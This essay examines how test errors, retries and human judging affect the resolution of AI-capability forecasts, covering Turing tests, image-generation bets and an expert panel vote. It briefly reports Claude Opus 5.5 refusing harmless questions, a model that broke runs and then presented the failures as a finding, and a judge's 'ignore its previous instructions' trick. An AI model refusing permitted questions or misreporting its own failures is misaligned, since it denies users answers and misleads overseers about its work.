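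To get back to 95% for the whole list, each test would have to detect its capability 99.5% of the time. On a 500-question exam, a model would only need a true accuracy of about 93% instead of 92%. But it has to be comfortably above every threshold, because a model with a true accuracy exactly at the 90% threshold on ten such exams would pass them all about once in 500 attempts. A test that consists of one conversation or one model car has no such margin, and the only way to make it more reliable is to repeat it.

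False passes become rarer as conditions are added. If the system lacks one capability, and the test for it has a 5% false-pass rate, the system must pass that test by mistake and also pass the nine others. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. If it lacks two capabilities, the probability is below 0.2%. A single attempt under the all-conditions rule is therefore strongly biased towards a "no" result.

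### Many attempts, one pass

Metaculus's questions about general AI resolve when the *first* system meets the conditions, so they give the world unlimited attempts. Using the same error rates, and assuming that attempts are independent:

| Attempts | At least one pass, all ten capabilities present | At least one pass, one capability missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3% |
| 2 | 84% | 6% |
| 5 | 99% | 15% |
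| 20 | nearly 100% | 47% |

Retrying nearly eliminates false fails but produces many more false passes. If companies try 20 systems that each lack one capability, there is almost an even chance that one of them will pass.

A pass also becomes weaker evidence with repeated attempts. A pass on a single attempt favours "all ten present" over "one missing" by 19 to 1. If all anyone knows is that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded, the ratio is only about 2 to 1. If the other 19 attempts are known to have failed, the result is strong evidence that something is missing, because a system with all ten capabilities should have passed about 12 times. A question writer could therefore make the test much more reliable by requiring developers to report every attempt, since they have an obvious reason to publish only the successful one.

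### Errors with a common cause

These calculations assume errors are independent, but they often aren't. Errors can be shared between the tests of one system, between repeated attempts by the same system, or between different systems.

A poorly chosen set-up can make a capable system fail all ten tests at once. Suppose half of each test's 5% false-fail rate comes from such a shared fault and the other half is independent. A fully capable system then passes the whole list 75% of the time, compared with 60% if all the errors were independent, because the false fails overlap. Shared faults also make false passes more common when a system lacks several capabilities, since one leak of all the answers could hide every gap.

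Benchmarks can share faults even when different organisations publish them. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong answers that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, so it can find questions with suspicious patterns of success. Of the questions Land's method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or a subjective answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Two conditions that use related benchmarks may therefore provide less separate evidence than they appear to.

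Repeated attempts by one model at the same task often have the same result. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again could help only on the tasks with mixed results.

If systems share an error, the 47% in the table is too high. Suppose the 5% false-pass rate means a one in 20 chance that the test's answers have leaked to everybody. Then either all 20 systems pass the faulty test or none do, and the chance that at least one passes the whole list drops from 47% to about 5%. But the error would be much harder to notice, because system after system would pass and each result would seem to confirm the others.

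### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how quickly small error rates add up. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with different details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools.

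The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To count as reliable on a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question four times and get all 16 answers right. The same five models were reliable on an average of 86% of families, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 6.6 points behind Astra on a single try to 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

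The size of the drop shows how far the errors were shared. This table uses averages for the five best models:

| Assumption | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|
| All 16 answers independent | 60% |
| Repeated answers as consistent as observed, four questions independent | 83% |
| Actual result | 86% |

Most of the difference between 60% and 86% comes from repeated answers to the same question. Astra, for example, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so it mostly failed the same questions every time. But failing one question did little to predict failure on the other three in the family. Kelly and colleagues found the same among the 12 best models, whose results were only 2 to 8 points higher than they would have been if the four questions were independent.

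Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and models rarely failed the other three questions.

This suggests that multiplying error rates across the different tests in a compound forecast may be roughly right for a strong model, but that 20 models from a few companies count as far fewer than 20 independent attempts. The evidence comes from only one benchmark, and its questions are much more alike than an exam and an Atari game are.

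Scores also fell when models had less time to reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped from 67.6% to 35.3% on the strict measure. Gemini 4 Carbon dropped from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Those refusals are false fails if the goal is to measure its abilities.

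Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable the models are in everyday use. They also audited the 251 families that people found easy enough and removed 115, mostly because of ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. Few benchmarks are checked that thoroughly before release, and a strict measure needs it more than most because one bad question ruins a whole family. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon, which would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

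It is also unclear how people would do, because they saw only one question from each family and answered it once. Individual people got 91% of the final questions right, and someone with that accuracy would probably make at least one mistake in 16 answers. A forecast that requires this consistency from AI may set a standard that few humans could meet.

### Exams and drug trials

Two older fields have dealt with the same arithmetic. One is testing, where specialists use the term "conjunctive standard" for a rule that requires a pass in every part of an exam. American accountants, for example, must pass all four sections of their licensing exam, and a high mark in one can't make up for a low mark in another.

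Examiners know that such rules fail some competent candidates. They can lower the pass mark by about one standard error, which in the 500-question example means requiring 444 right answers instead of 450. A model with a true accuracy of 90% then passes 83% of the time instead of 54%, but a model with a true accuracy of 88% passes 32% of the time instead of 9%. Examiners can also average the section scores, but that changes what the exam requires.

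Candidates for the accountants' exam can keep the sections they have passed, for a limited time, and retake only the others. With ten tests and one retake for each, a fully capable system would pass 98% of the time instead of 60%, while a system that lacks one capability would pass about 10% of the time instead of 3%. That seems a worthwhile trade-off for a compound forecast if the retake uses new questions and the system stays the same. If developers can retrain the model between sections, they can fix each failure separately, and the retake tests a different system.

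In clinical trials, a primary endpoint is a result used to decide whether the drug has worked. Some trials have several and must succeed on all of them. For Alzheimer's drugs, American regulators traditionally wanted to see a benefit in thinking and memory and also in patients' daily functioning or general condition.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Roger Berger published a general theory of it in 1982. The trial starts from the hypothesis that the drug fails on at least one endpoint, and rejects it only if the test for every endpoint is positive. If each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the whole trial has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This is because a drug that doesn't improve memory can pass only if the memory test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the other results are. The trial therefore needs no stricter threshold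 to make up for having many endpoints. If success on any one of ten independent endpoints were enough, a useless drug would succeed about 40% of the time.

Requiring a pass on every condition makes false fails more likely. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two endpoints has only a 64% chance of detecting both if the results are independent. Drug companies can compensate by enrolling more patients, and regulators can require fewer endpoints. For migraine drugs, regulators used to require separate benefits for pain, nausea, sensitivity to light, and sensitivity to sound, but later accepted benefits for pain and whichever other symptom bothered the patient most.

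The 5% guarantee applies to one trial of one drug. When a question asks about the first AI system to pass everything, each system must meet every condition, but any number of systems can try and a pass by any one of them settles the question. To keep the overall false-pass risk at 5% over 20 independent attempts, each attempt would need a false-pass rate of about 0.26%.

Drug regulators have traditionally dealt with lucky results by asking for a second trial, and a forecast question could similarly require a second pass. If 20 systems each lack one capability, requiring them to pass the full list twice, with fresh questions the second time, lowers the chance that at least one passes falsely from 47% to 2%. A fully capable system would pass twice only 36% of the time, but with five such systems there would be an 89% chance that at least one does. The second pass would add little if leaked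 answers caused the first one and the new questions had leaked too.

### Scores when the resolution is wrong

A test error can make a resolution wrong when the question is whether AI will have a capability and the test is only the means of finding out. If the question is instead whether a system will score 90% on a named test, a 90% reached by luck still correctly resolves it as yes.

Let *a* be the false-fail rate of the whole resolution process, *b* its false-pass rate, and *p* the probability that AI really has the capabilities. The probability of an official yes is

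r = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose Mira thinks there is a 70% chance that a system will have all ten capabilities by the deadline, and that otherwise it will lack exactly one. The organiser tests it once. With the error rates from before, *a* is 40% and *b* is 3%, so the chance of an official yes is 43%.

Mira's expected Brier score is 0.32 if she reports 70% and 0.245 if she reports 43%. Tom, who thinks the capabilities are 43% likely and never considers test errors, would also report 43%. His expected score would be better than Mira's if she honestly reported 70%, even if she is right about AI and he is wrong. Readers may also mistake a forecast of 43% for doubt about AI when it is mostly doubt about the tests.

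An organiser who knows the error rates can correct for this. The simplest way is to ask Mira for her belief about the capabilities, convert her 70% to 43% with the formula, and score the 43% against the official result. Stating what she believes then gives her the best expected score, as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1.

The organiser can also correct the Brier scores themselves. Let S₁ be the score a forecast would get for a yes and S₀ the score for a no. The corrected scores are:

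- After an official yes: [(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b)
- After an official no: [(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b)

For Mira's 70%, S₁ is 0.09 and S₀ is 0.49. The corrected score is −0.19 after an official yes and 0.51 after an official no. If the system really has the capabilities, the official result is yes 60% of the time, so her average corrected score is 0.6 × (−0.19) + 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.09, the score she should have received. The correction also gives the right average when the true answer is no. But a single corrected score can be far from the true one, or even negative, so this method is more useful for a tournament with hundreds of questions than for one compound forecast.

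Both corrections also depend on good estimates of the error rates. Suppose the organiser assumes a false-fail rate of 40% when it is really 20%. The chance of an official yes is then 57%, and Mira would get the best expected score by claiming to be 95% sure of the capabilities instead of her actual 70%. An audit can estimate the error rates of a written benchmark, but no one has run a two-hour Turing test or a model-car assembly test often enough to know theirs. The false-pass rate also depends on how many capabilities are missing, which is part of what is being forecast.

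## What happens when a condition depends on human judgement?

Someone has to judge whether a conversation or a picture meets a condition, and another person might judge differently. There is no answer key for an auditor to check for mistakes, as there is with an exam. The Turing test is the best-known condition that depends on human judgement, and both of Metaculus's questions about general AI include a version of it.

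### One model, several results

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at once for five minutes, then had to pick the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 paid workers from the website Prolific, produced 1,023 usable games, typically with only eight messages each.

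Some models got basic instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and other background. Others also got the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, knows little about the world and usually answers in fewer than five words. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
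| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's result, so a question writer who doesn't specify the instructions has left a great deal of the outcome open.

The result also depended on the judges. Prolific workers picked Llama with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person, but students did not, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. Judges' knowledge of language models had no consistent effect on their accuracy, but what they typed did. Most made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges made strange remarks to see the reaction, or tried tricks such as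 telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Judges trained in these tactics would probably identify more machines, but Jones and Bergen did not test that. They also left longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for correct answers to later work.

In one Turing test study, an AI passed unless judges picked it as the human significantly less than half the time. This rule makes a test with fewer games easier to pass. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 with basic instructions won 32 of 76 games (42%), which was not significantly below half. If it had won the same share of twice as many games, it would have failed.

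The same problem affects a later test in Finland. Its designers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but the model passed by the criterion they had registered in advance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, in which the judges' final answers were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, judges who are right about two-thirds of the time in the long run could also have produced this result.

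The Finnish judges also gave assessments during the conversation. They were undecided in 24% of those and in only 8% of their final answers, but they were hardly better than chance in either. A few more minutes seem to have made them more willing to give a verdict, but not more accurate.

A model that usually passes a five-minute test could still fail most two-hour tests. If a judge has a 5% chance of catching the model out in any five minutes, independently of what happened before, the model would pass a five-minute test 95% of the time but a two-hour test only 29% of the time.

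### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to charity, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules for a trial:

- Three judges each interview four candidates by text, for two hours per candidate. One candidate is a computer and three are people, and all of them may invent a life story.
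- Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The computer must pass both parts, and even a perfect imitator would fail nearly half of all trials. Suppose judges can't tell the four candidates apart, so they rank them at random and each calls whichever candidate they ranked last the machine. The computer then passes the ranking 56% of the time. Whenever it passes the ranking, it also passes the other part, because a candidate that two judges put last has the lowest median. A model that judges find more human than real people, as GPT-4.5 was in the five-minute games, would do better.

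A session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. If there were three trials and the rankings were random, the computer would pass all three 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time and at least one 92% of the time. A committee will write more detailed procedures and can set the required number, ideally before anyone sees a result. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on the committee or appoint someone, and those two members choose a third. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses.

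The committee also appoints the judges, "using its best judgment". The rules don't require them to have any expertise, so a forecaster has to guess whether the judges will be ordinary people or specialists who know the relevant tricks.

Kurzweil has already declined to claim victory on a doubtful result. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges, against a pass mark of 30%. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript and predicted a long period of dubious claims. By the contest's 30% mark, GPT-4.5 and Llama would both have passed without a persona, and ELIZA would have fallen only three points short among Prolific workers.

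Several forecasting questions are versions of the Turing test bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor. The Metaculus version, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), had a forecast of 85% in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. The Manifold market resolves yes only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so it could resolve no even if AI is good enough, because nobody organises a proper session. This may not explain the gap, since the two forecasts also come from different dates and different crowds. Manifold's *AGI When?* avoids depending on the foundation by accepting any test of similarly high quality, but somebody then has to decide which tests are good enough.

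### A bet about five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 about image generators. The best one at the time, DALL-E 2, drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. If the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought solving this would take a real understanding of the world. Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve it within three years.

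Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* lists the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best available model, which Alexander could choose, would draw ten images for each of five descriptions:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
- Digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail.
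- 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick.
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

Under this count rule, Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts each produced at least one image, out of ten, that was right in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

That September, Alexander announced that he had already won. He had persuaded someone with access to Google's Imagen to run the descriptions, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. Imagen refused to draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Many readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI output, had ten of his raters look at the pictures. Surge AI reported that nine accepted an image of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, and nobody thought the robot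 looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Surge AI tried again in January 2024 with five raters. DALL-E 3 succeeded on the cat and the farmer, one short of a win, and Midjourney failed every prompt. Around the end of that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five. Alexander later reviewed a set of Imagen 3 pictures from December and gave the model three, because the raven wasn't in stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. He couldn't reach Chen for a verdict, so he let the bet continue.

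On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the descriptions through GPT-4o. Alexander scored the results five out of five, all on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won the bet (Astral Codex Ten, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*).

### Three different disputes

People argued about this bet for three years, but not always about the same thing.

Some of the arguments were about what the words meant. The wording allowed either the man or the cat to be wearing the top hat, though most raters assumed the cat. Raters rejected one picture because the bell was on the llama's rump rather than its tail. The original terms didn't mention robots, so it was unclear whether a robot farmer had to look like a farmer. Alexander thought substituting robots had made the task harder and that the picture deserved some leniency.

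Other arguments were about what the pictures showed. Some raters saw a bell on the llama and others saw a globe. Many of the basketballs looked orange. Even in 2025, Gwern called the ball red only after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole image. A better definition of "red basketball" might have helped a little, but someone would still have had to judge the ball's color.

The third dispute was about who could decide. The bet named Gwern as judge, but only for disagreements between the two bettors. Alexander announced the first win himself, then accepted the verdict of Chen, who had no role in the original terms. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on whether Chen was satisfied. The community forecast was 90% and the question resolved no, which gives a Brier score of 0.81. Alexander mentions another forecast of 62% and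 quotes angry comments about Chen from people who had expected a yes.

We can't tell from that score whether forecasters were too optimistic about image generators or misjudged how strict Chen would be. DALL-E 3 was one success short, and Surge AI thought two of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures were close. In one, the fox had lipstick but seemed to float beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but one person who described the picture saw a cherry in the fox's mouth.

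The terms of the bet were also disputed. In the comments on a post by Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of language models, Vitor said that taking the best of ten images made the task too easy, which he had realised soon after making the bet. A model that gets a description right 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten. DALL-E 3 therefore got the same credit for the farmer, with two correct images in ten, as for the cat, with nine. Google's Parti, however, missed a third success in 2022 because its first correct image was the eleventh.

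Marcus accepted the settlement but not the conclusion that AI had mastered the skill. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He gave GPT-4o a new one, with characters such as a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. The objection is fair, but it would go too far to say that the model had only memorised the five scenes. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and correctly drew a new scene with a scientist, a nightclub, a blue frisbee and a basketball. It had improved a lot at short descriptions but was still unreliable with long ones. Alexander found the same with a harder prompt of his own.

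### How often do judges agree?

Experts who grade complex professional work by AI agree with each other about 71% of the time, according to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*. An AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a person's. This complicates scoring forecasts, because the systems that come close to a threshold are usually the strongest.

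If the judgement is a simple yes or no, and each expert independently has the same chance of being right, 71% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. If a forecast has ten such conditions, each judged by one expert, a system that meets all ten would receive ten correct verdicts only about 14% of the time.

Agreement is higher in some other fields. No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, found that an AI's decisions matched 81% of 3,640 decisions by human judges. The human judges in an earlier round had agreed with each other 87% of the time. RAND found that AI graders using a single scoring guide sometimes matched or beat people who weren't experts in the subject, and that more complicated systems of AI graders did worse.

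These results suggest that AI judges are only slightly less consistent than people. But an AI judge can be biased towards related models. The grader in the study of professional work was a version of GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when grading capable OpenAI models. If an AI developer reports that one of its own models gave its newest model a good grade, that result should therefore carry very little weight.

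AI judges can also resolve forecast questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them in January. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and a fourth agent from another company broke ties. The three copies disagreed on 131 questions, or 9%. A human expert checked a random 100 and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled. On their own, the three copies would have annulled no questions, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking that the source was allowed.

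Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Neither figure is a good guide to how often people will dispute a condition that depends on judgement. AI reviewers and a check for duplicates had already removed nearly 90% of the draft questions, partly for ambiguity, and most of the remaining questions were about topics such as court cases, markets and government policy. The expert annulled three questions, all because of missing data rather than unclear wording. A separate group of forecasters rated 149 of the questions and considered 12 ambiguous or otherwise badly flawed, so some disagreement about what counts as clear remains even after careful filtering.

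### When hand grading and benchmarks disagree

Epoch AI has tried hand grading on a larger scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test with 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Six models each had one attempt at each task, with about the same information a new employee would get. The graders used rubrics that applied the standards they would use for a colleague, and a model's score was the share of rubric items it met.

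Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They warn that a score of 65% still means the model failed the task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A rubric can give substantial credit to a report like that even though its main conclusion is wrong.

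In November, Hong tested newer versions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again, but Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A forecast that OpenAI's model would match Anthropic's would be right by the index but clearly wrong by the hand grading.

Part of the gap may be luck. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a model that gets 20% on a task instead of 100% loses seven points from its average. A 17-point gap would take more than two such low scores, so the difference is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The grading standards also come from a single employer. Still, the hand grading seems the better guide for a forecast about office work, because it covers planning and interpretation, which the models found harder than well-defined coding and data analysis.

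Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for more of this kind of subjective testing, since benchmarks all seem to have the same limits. Its author, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own tasks. The AI failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. He is well placed to judge whether the work is good enough, but someone else with the same job might set a different standard.

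The difficulty is greater when one person chooses both the threshold and the evidence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, he concluded that it was "almost" there. He acknowledges that he chose the definition himself, and the post is useful as an experienced user's opinion. His judgement would be a poor way to resolve a forecast, because the definition doesn't specify which experts or tasks to count, and a slightly more generous judge could conclude that the model already meets it.

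### Remedies and their costs

Naming a judge in advance settles who may decide. It worked for Alexander and Vitor, whose judge was still available after three years and gave a verdict that even Marcus accepted. But Chen had become unreachable by late 2024, and a question that depended on him alone could not have been resolved. Under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules, the foundation can appoint replacements, who should represent the absent bettor's views as well as they can. Another problem is that people have to forecast the judge's temperament as well as the progress of AI. A judge can reduce this problem by publishing a few verdicts on existing systems before forecasting starts.

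Blind grading, in which judges don't know which system produced the work, guards against favouritism. Surge AI showed 20 raters pictures by DALL-E 2 and Imagen without naming the systems. The raters preferred DALL-E 2 for two of the five descriptions, including the farmer, although Alexander had given DALL-E 2 a score of zero and counted Imagen's farmer as a success. He wanted Imagen to succeed and knew which pictures it had made, so the difference isn't surprising.

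Surge AI also tried hiding the descriptions and asking people what they saw. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail, which is good evidence that neither was clearly visible. But nobody mentioned a factory in the cat picture either, and most raters who knew that description accepted images made from it. People leave out dull details when they describe a picture, so this method would fail some correct images. With written work, it is also hard to hide which model produced the text, since regular users can often recognise a model by its style.

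Worked examples help clarify what the words in a condition mean. If Alexander and Vitor had agreed on sample pictures of a bell just barely on a tail and a ball just barely red, they would have prevented several arguments, though they could hardly have foreseen the robots. Publishing examples also tells developers what to train on, as Marcus complained. A bettor could publish the examples and give a third party a sealed set of similar descriptions for the actual test, but then everyone has to trust that person, and forecasters know less about how hard the test will be.

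Several judges are better than one if their mistakes are independent. With judges who are each right 82% of the time, a majority of three is right 92% of the time and a majority of five 96%. For ten judged conditions, the chance that a fully capable system gets ten correct verdicts rises from 14% with one judge to about 42% with three and 66% with five. Requiring all three judges to pass the system would be much harsher, rejecting a capable system on a single condition 44% of the time. Extra judges don't help when everyone misreads an ambiguous phrase the same way, so the conditions still need clear wording.

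The organiser has to state the voting rule beforehand. Surge AI listed the llama among the pictures that a majority had accepted, although only five of the ten raters had accepted it, and then concluded that the result was arguable. An odd number of raters would have prevented the tie. The bet was unaffected, because Imagen would have had only two successes even with the llama counted.

The main burden is the judges' time. One trial under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules takes 24 hours of interviews, so a session of three takes at least 72, and specialists who can tell a good model from a person may not volunteer. Ordinary forecast questions take far less time. The expert who checked the answers for Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes for each. A platform with many questions could let AI agents answer the easy ones and send the rest to people, but people should also check a random sample of the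 answers on which all the agents agree, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

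## Can a panel's vote decide whether a scenario has come true?

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to have its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) vote on whether AI progress up to 2030 has been "rapid". This is a much broader judgement than whether a basketball is red, which one judge can decide.

When the institute published the first results in November 2025, LEAP had 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that panelists answer five or six questions about once a month and explain their answers in writing. Experts can earn $2,000 a year, and superforecasters half that. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and superforecasters spent 90.

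### The three scenarios

The first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Each scenario combines many capabilities, including these:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | PhD-level literature reviews, but rarely solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
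| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any American home, as fast as most people | Do this anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing |

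A capability counts if some AI system has it, even if nobody uses it, so different systems can supply different capabilities. The system must be about as reliable as people who did the task professionally in 2025, and the computing must cost no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for "the same amount of time". That phrase is ambiguous when AI is faster. If a model finishes an eight-hour job in ten minutes, the limit could be eight hours' pay or ten minutes' pay.

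In December 2030 the institute will ask panelists which scenario best matches the progress so far. The instructions allow for slow progress in some areas of AI and rapid progress in others, but don't specify how much each area should count. A panelist who cares most about science and one who cares most about robots could agree on every fact and still vote differently.

The mix of voters could also change. The question describes a panel with 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, and the institute will recruit a similar panel if LEAP changes a lot or no longer exists. But the experts who answered the early surveys were 22% computer scientists and 24% economists. If 40% of computer scientists and 20% of everyone else chose "rapid", that scenario would get 28% of the votes from the first mix and 24% from the second. That difference is small, and Murphy and colleagues found no systematic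 disagreement between the professions in 2025.

### What did the 23% mean?

In 2025 the experts estimated what share of panelists would choose each scenario. On average, they expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The average estimate for rapid was 14% among superforecasters and 26% among the public.

The original paper reported the experts' figure as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a respondent thinks an Icelandic volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050. If a survey asks her what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it erupted, it's unclear how she should answer, because either nearly all of them will say so or nearly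 none will.

A blogger called titotal took up the argument and separated three questions:

- Will progress be rapid?
- Will "rapid" get the most votes?
- What share of panelists will vote for "rapid"?

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. That gives the panel a 21% chance of choosing "rapid" correctly (0.23 × 0.9) and a 15% chance of choosing it wrongly (0.77 × 0.2). She should give "rapid" a 36% chance of winning the vote, although she gives rapid progress itself only 23%.

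The panel here misses rapid progress 10% of the time when it has happened and reports it 20% of the time when it hasn't. With these error rates, a "rapid" verdict is more likely than rapid progress itself for a forecaster who gives rapid progress less than a 67% chance, and less likely for one who gives it more. The verdict can be more likely than rapid progress even if the panel has no bias towards "rapid". If the panel is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should give a "rapid" verdict a 28% chance.

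For the share of votes, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 would if it isn't. (The post gives 13 at one point, but its totals require 11.) The expert expects about 20 votes on average, or 35%. That is her best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which uses squared error. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be the more likely of the two results, 11 votes.

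| What the expert estimates | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| Chance that "rapid" wins the vote | 36% |
| Share of votes for "rapid", squared error | 35% |
| Share of votes for "rapid", absolute error | 19% |

Squared error also solves the volcano puzzle. If there is a 51% chance that all the volcanologists will vote yes and a 49% chance that all will vote no, the best forecast of the vote share is 51%, even though that share will never occur. The expected vote share therefore equals the probability of the event if the voters are certain to be unanimous and right. A panel that has to weigh abilities as different as writing novels and doing plumbing is unlikely to be unanimous or right.

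If the experts answered exactly what LEAP asked, and all expected the panel to vote as in titotal's example, their average answer of 23% would imply only about a 6% chance of rapid progress.

But some forecasters on the panel probably answered a different question. One of them, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread the question as being about which scenario would get the most votes. The question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. The institute had already excluded another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways. The 23% therefore probably combines answers to different questions, and those answers can't now be separated.

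### The correction and the defence

By early December 2025 the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, quoted the new wording when he summarised the results on his blog that month. Copies of the original paper are still online.

The institute still defends asking about votes, because votes can be counted, whereas nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people disagree in 2030 about what happened. titotal accepted this as a reason to include some questions that can be scored, but wanted the experts' own opinions too. The institute sometimes asks for those. In the same survey, it asked panelists how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of inventions such as electricity. It told them that the question would not resolve because it is "inherently subjective", and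 offered prizes for the best explanations instead.

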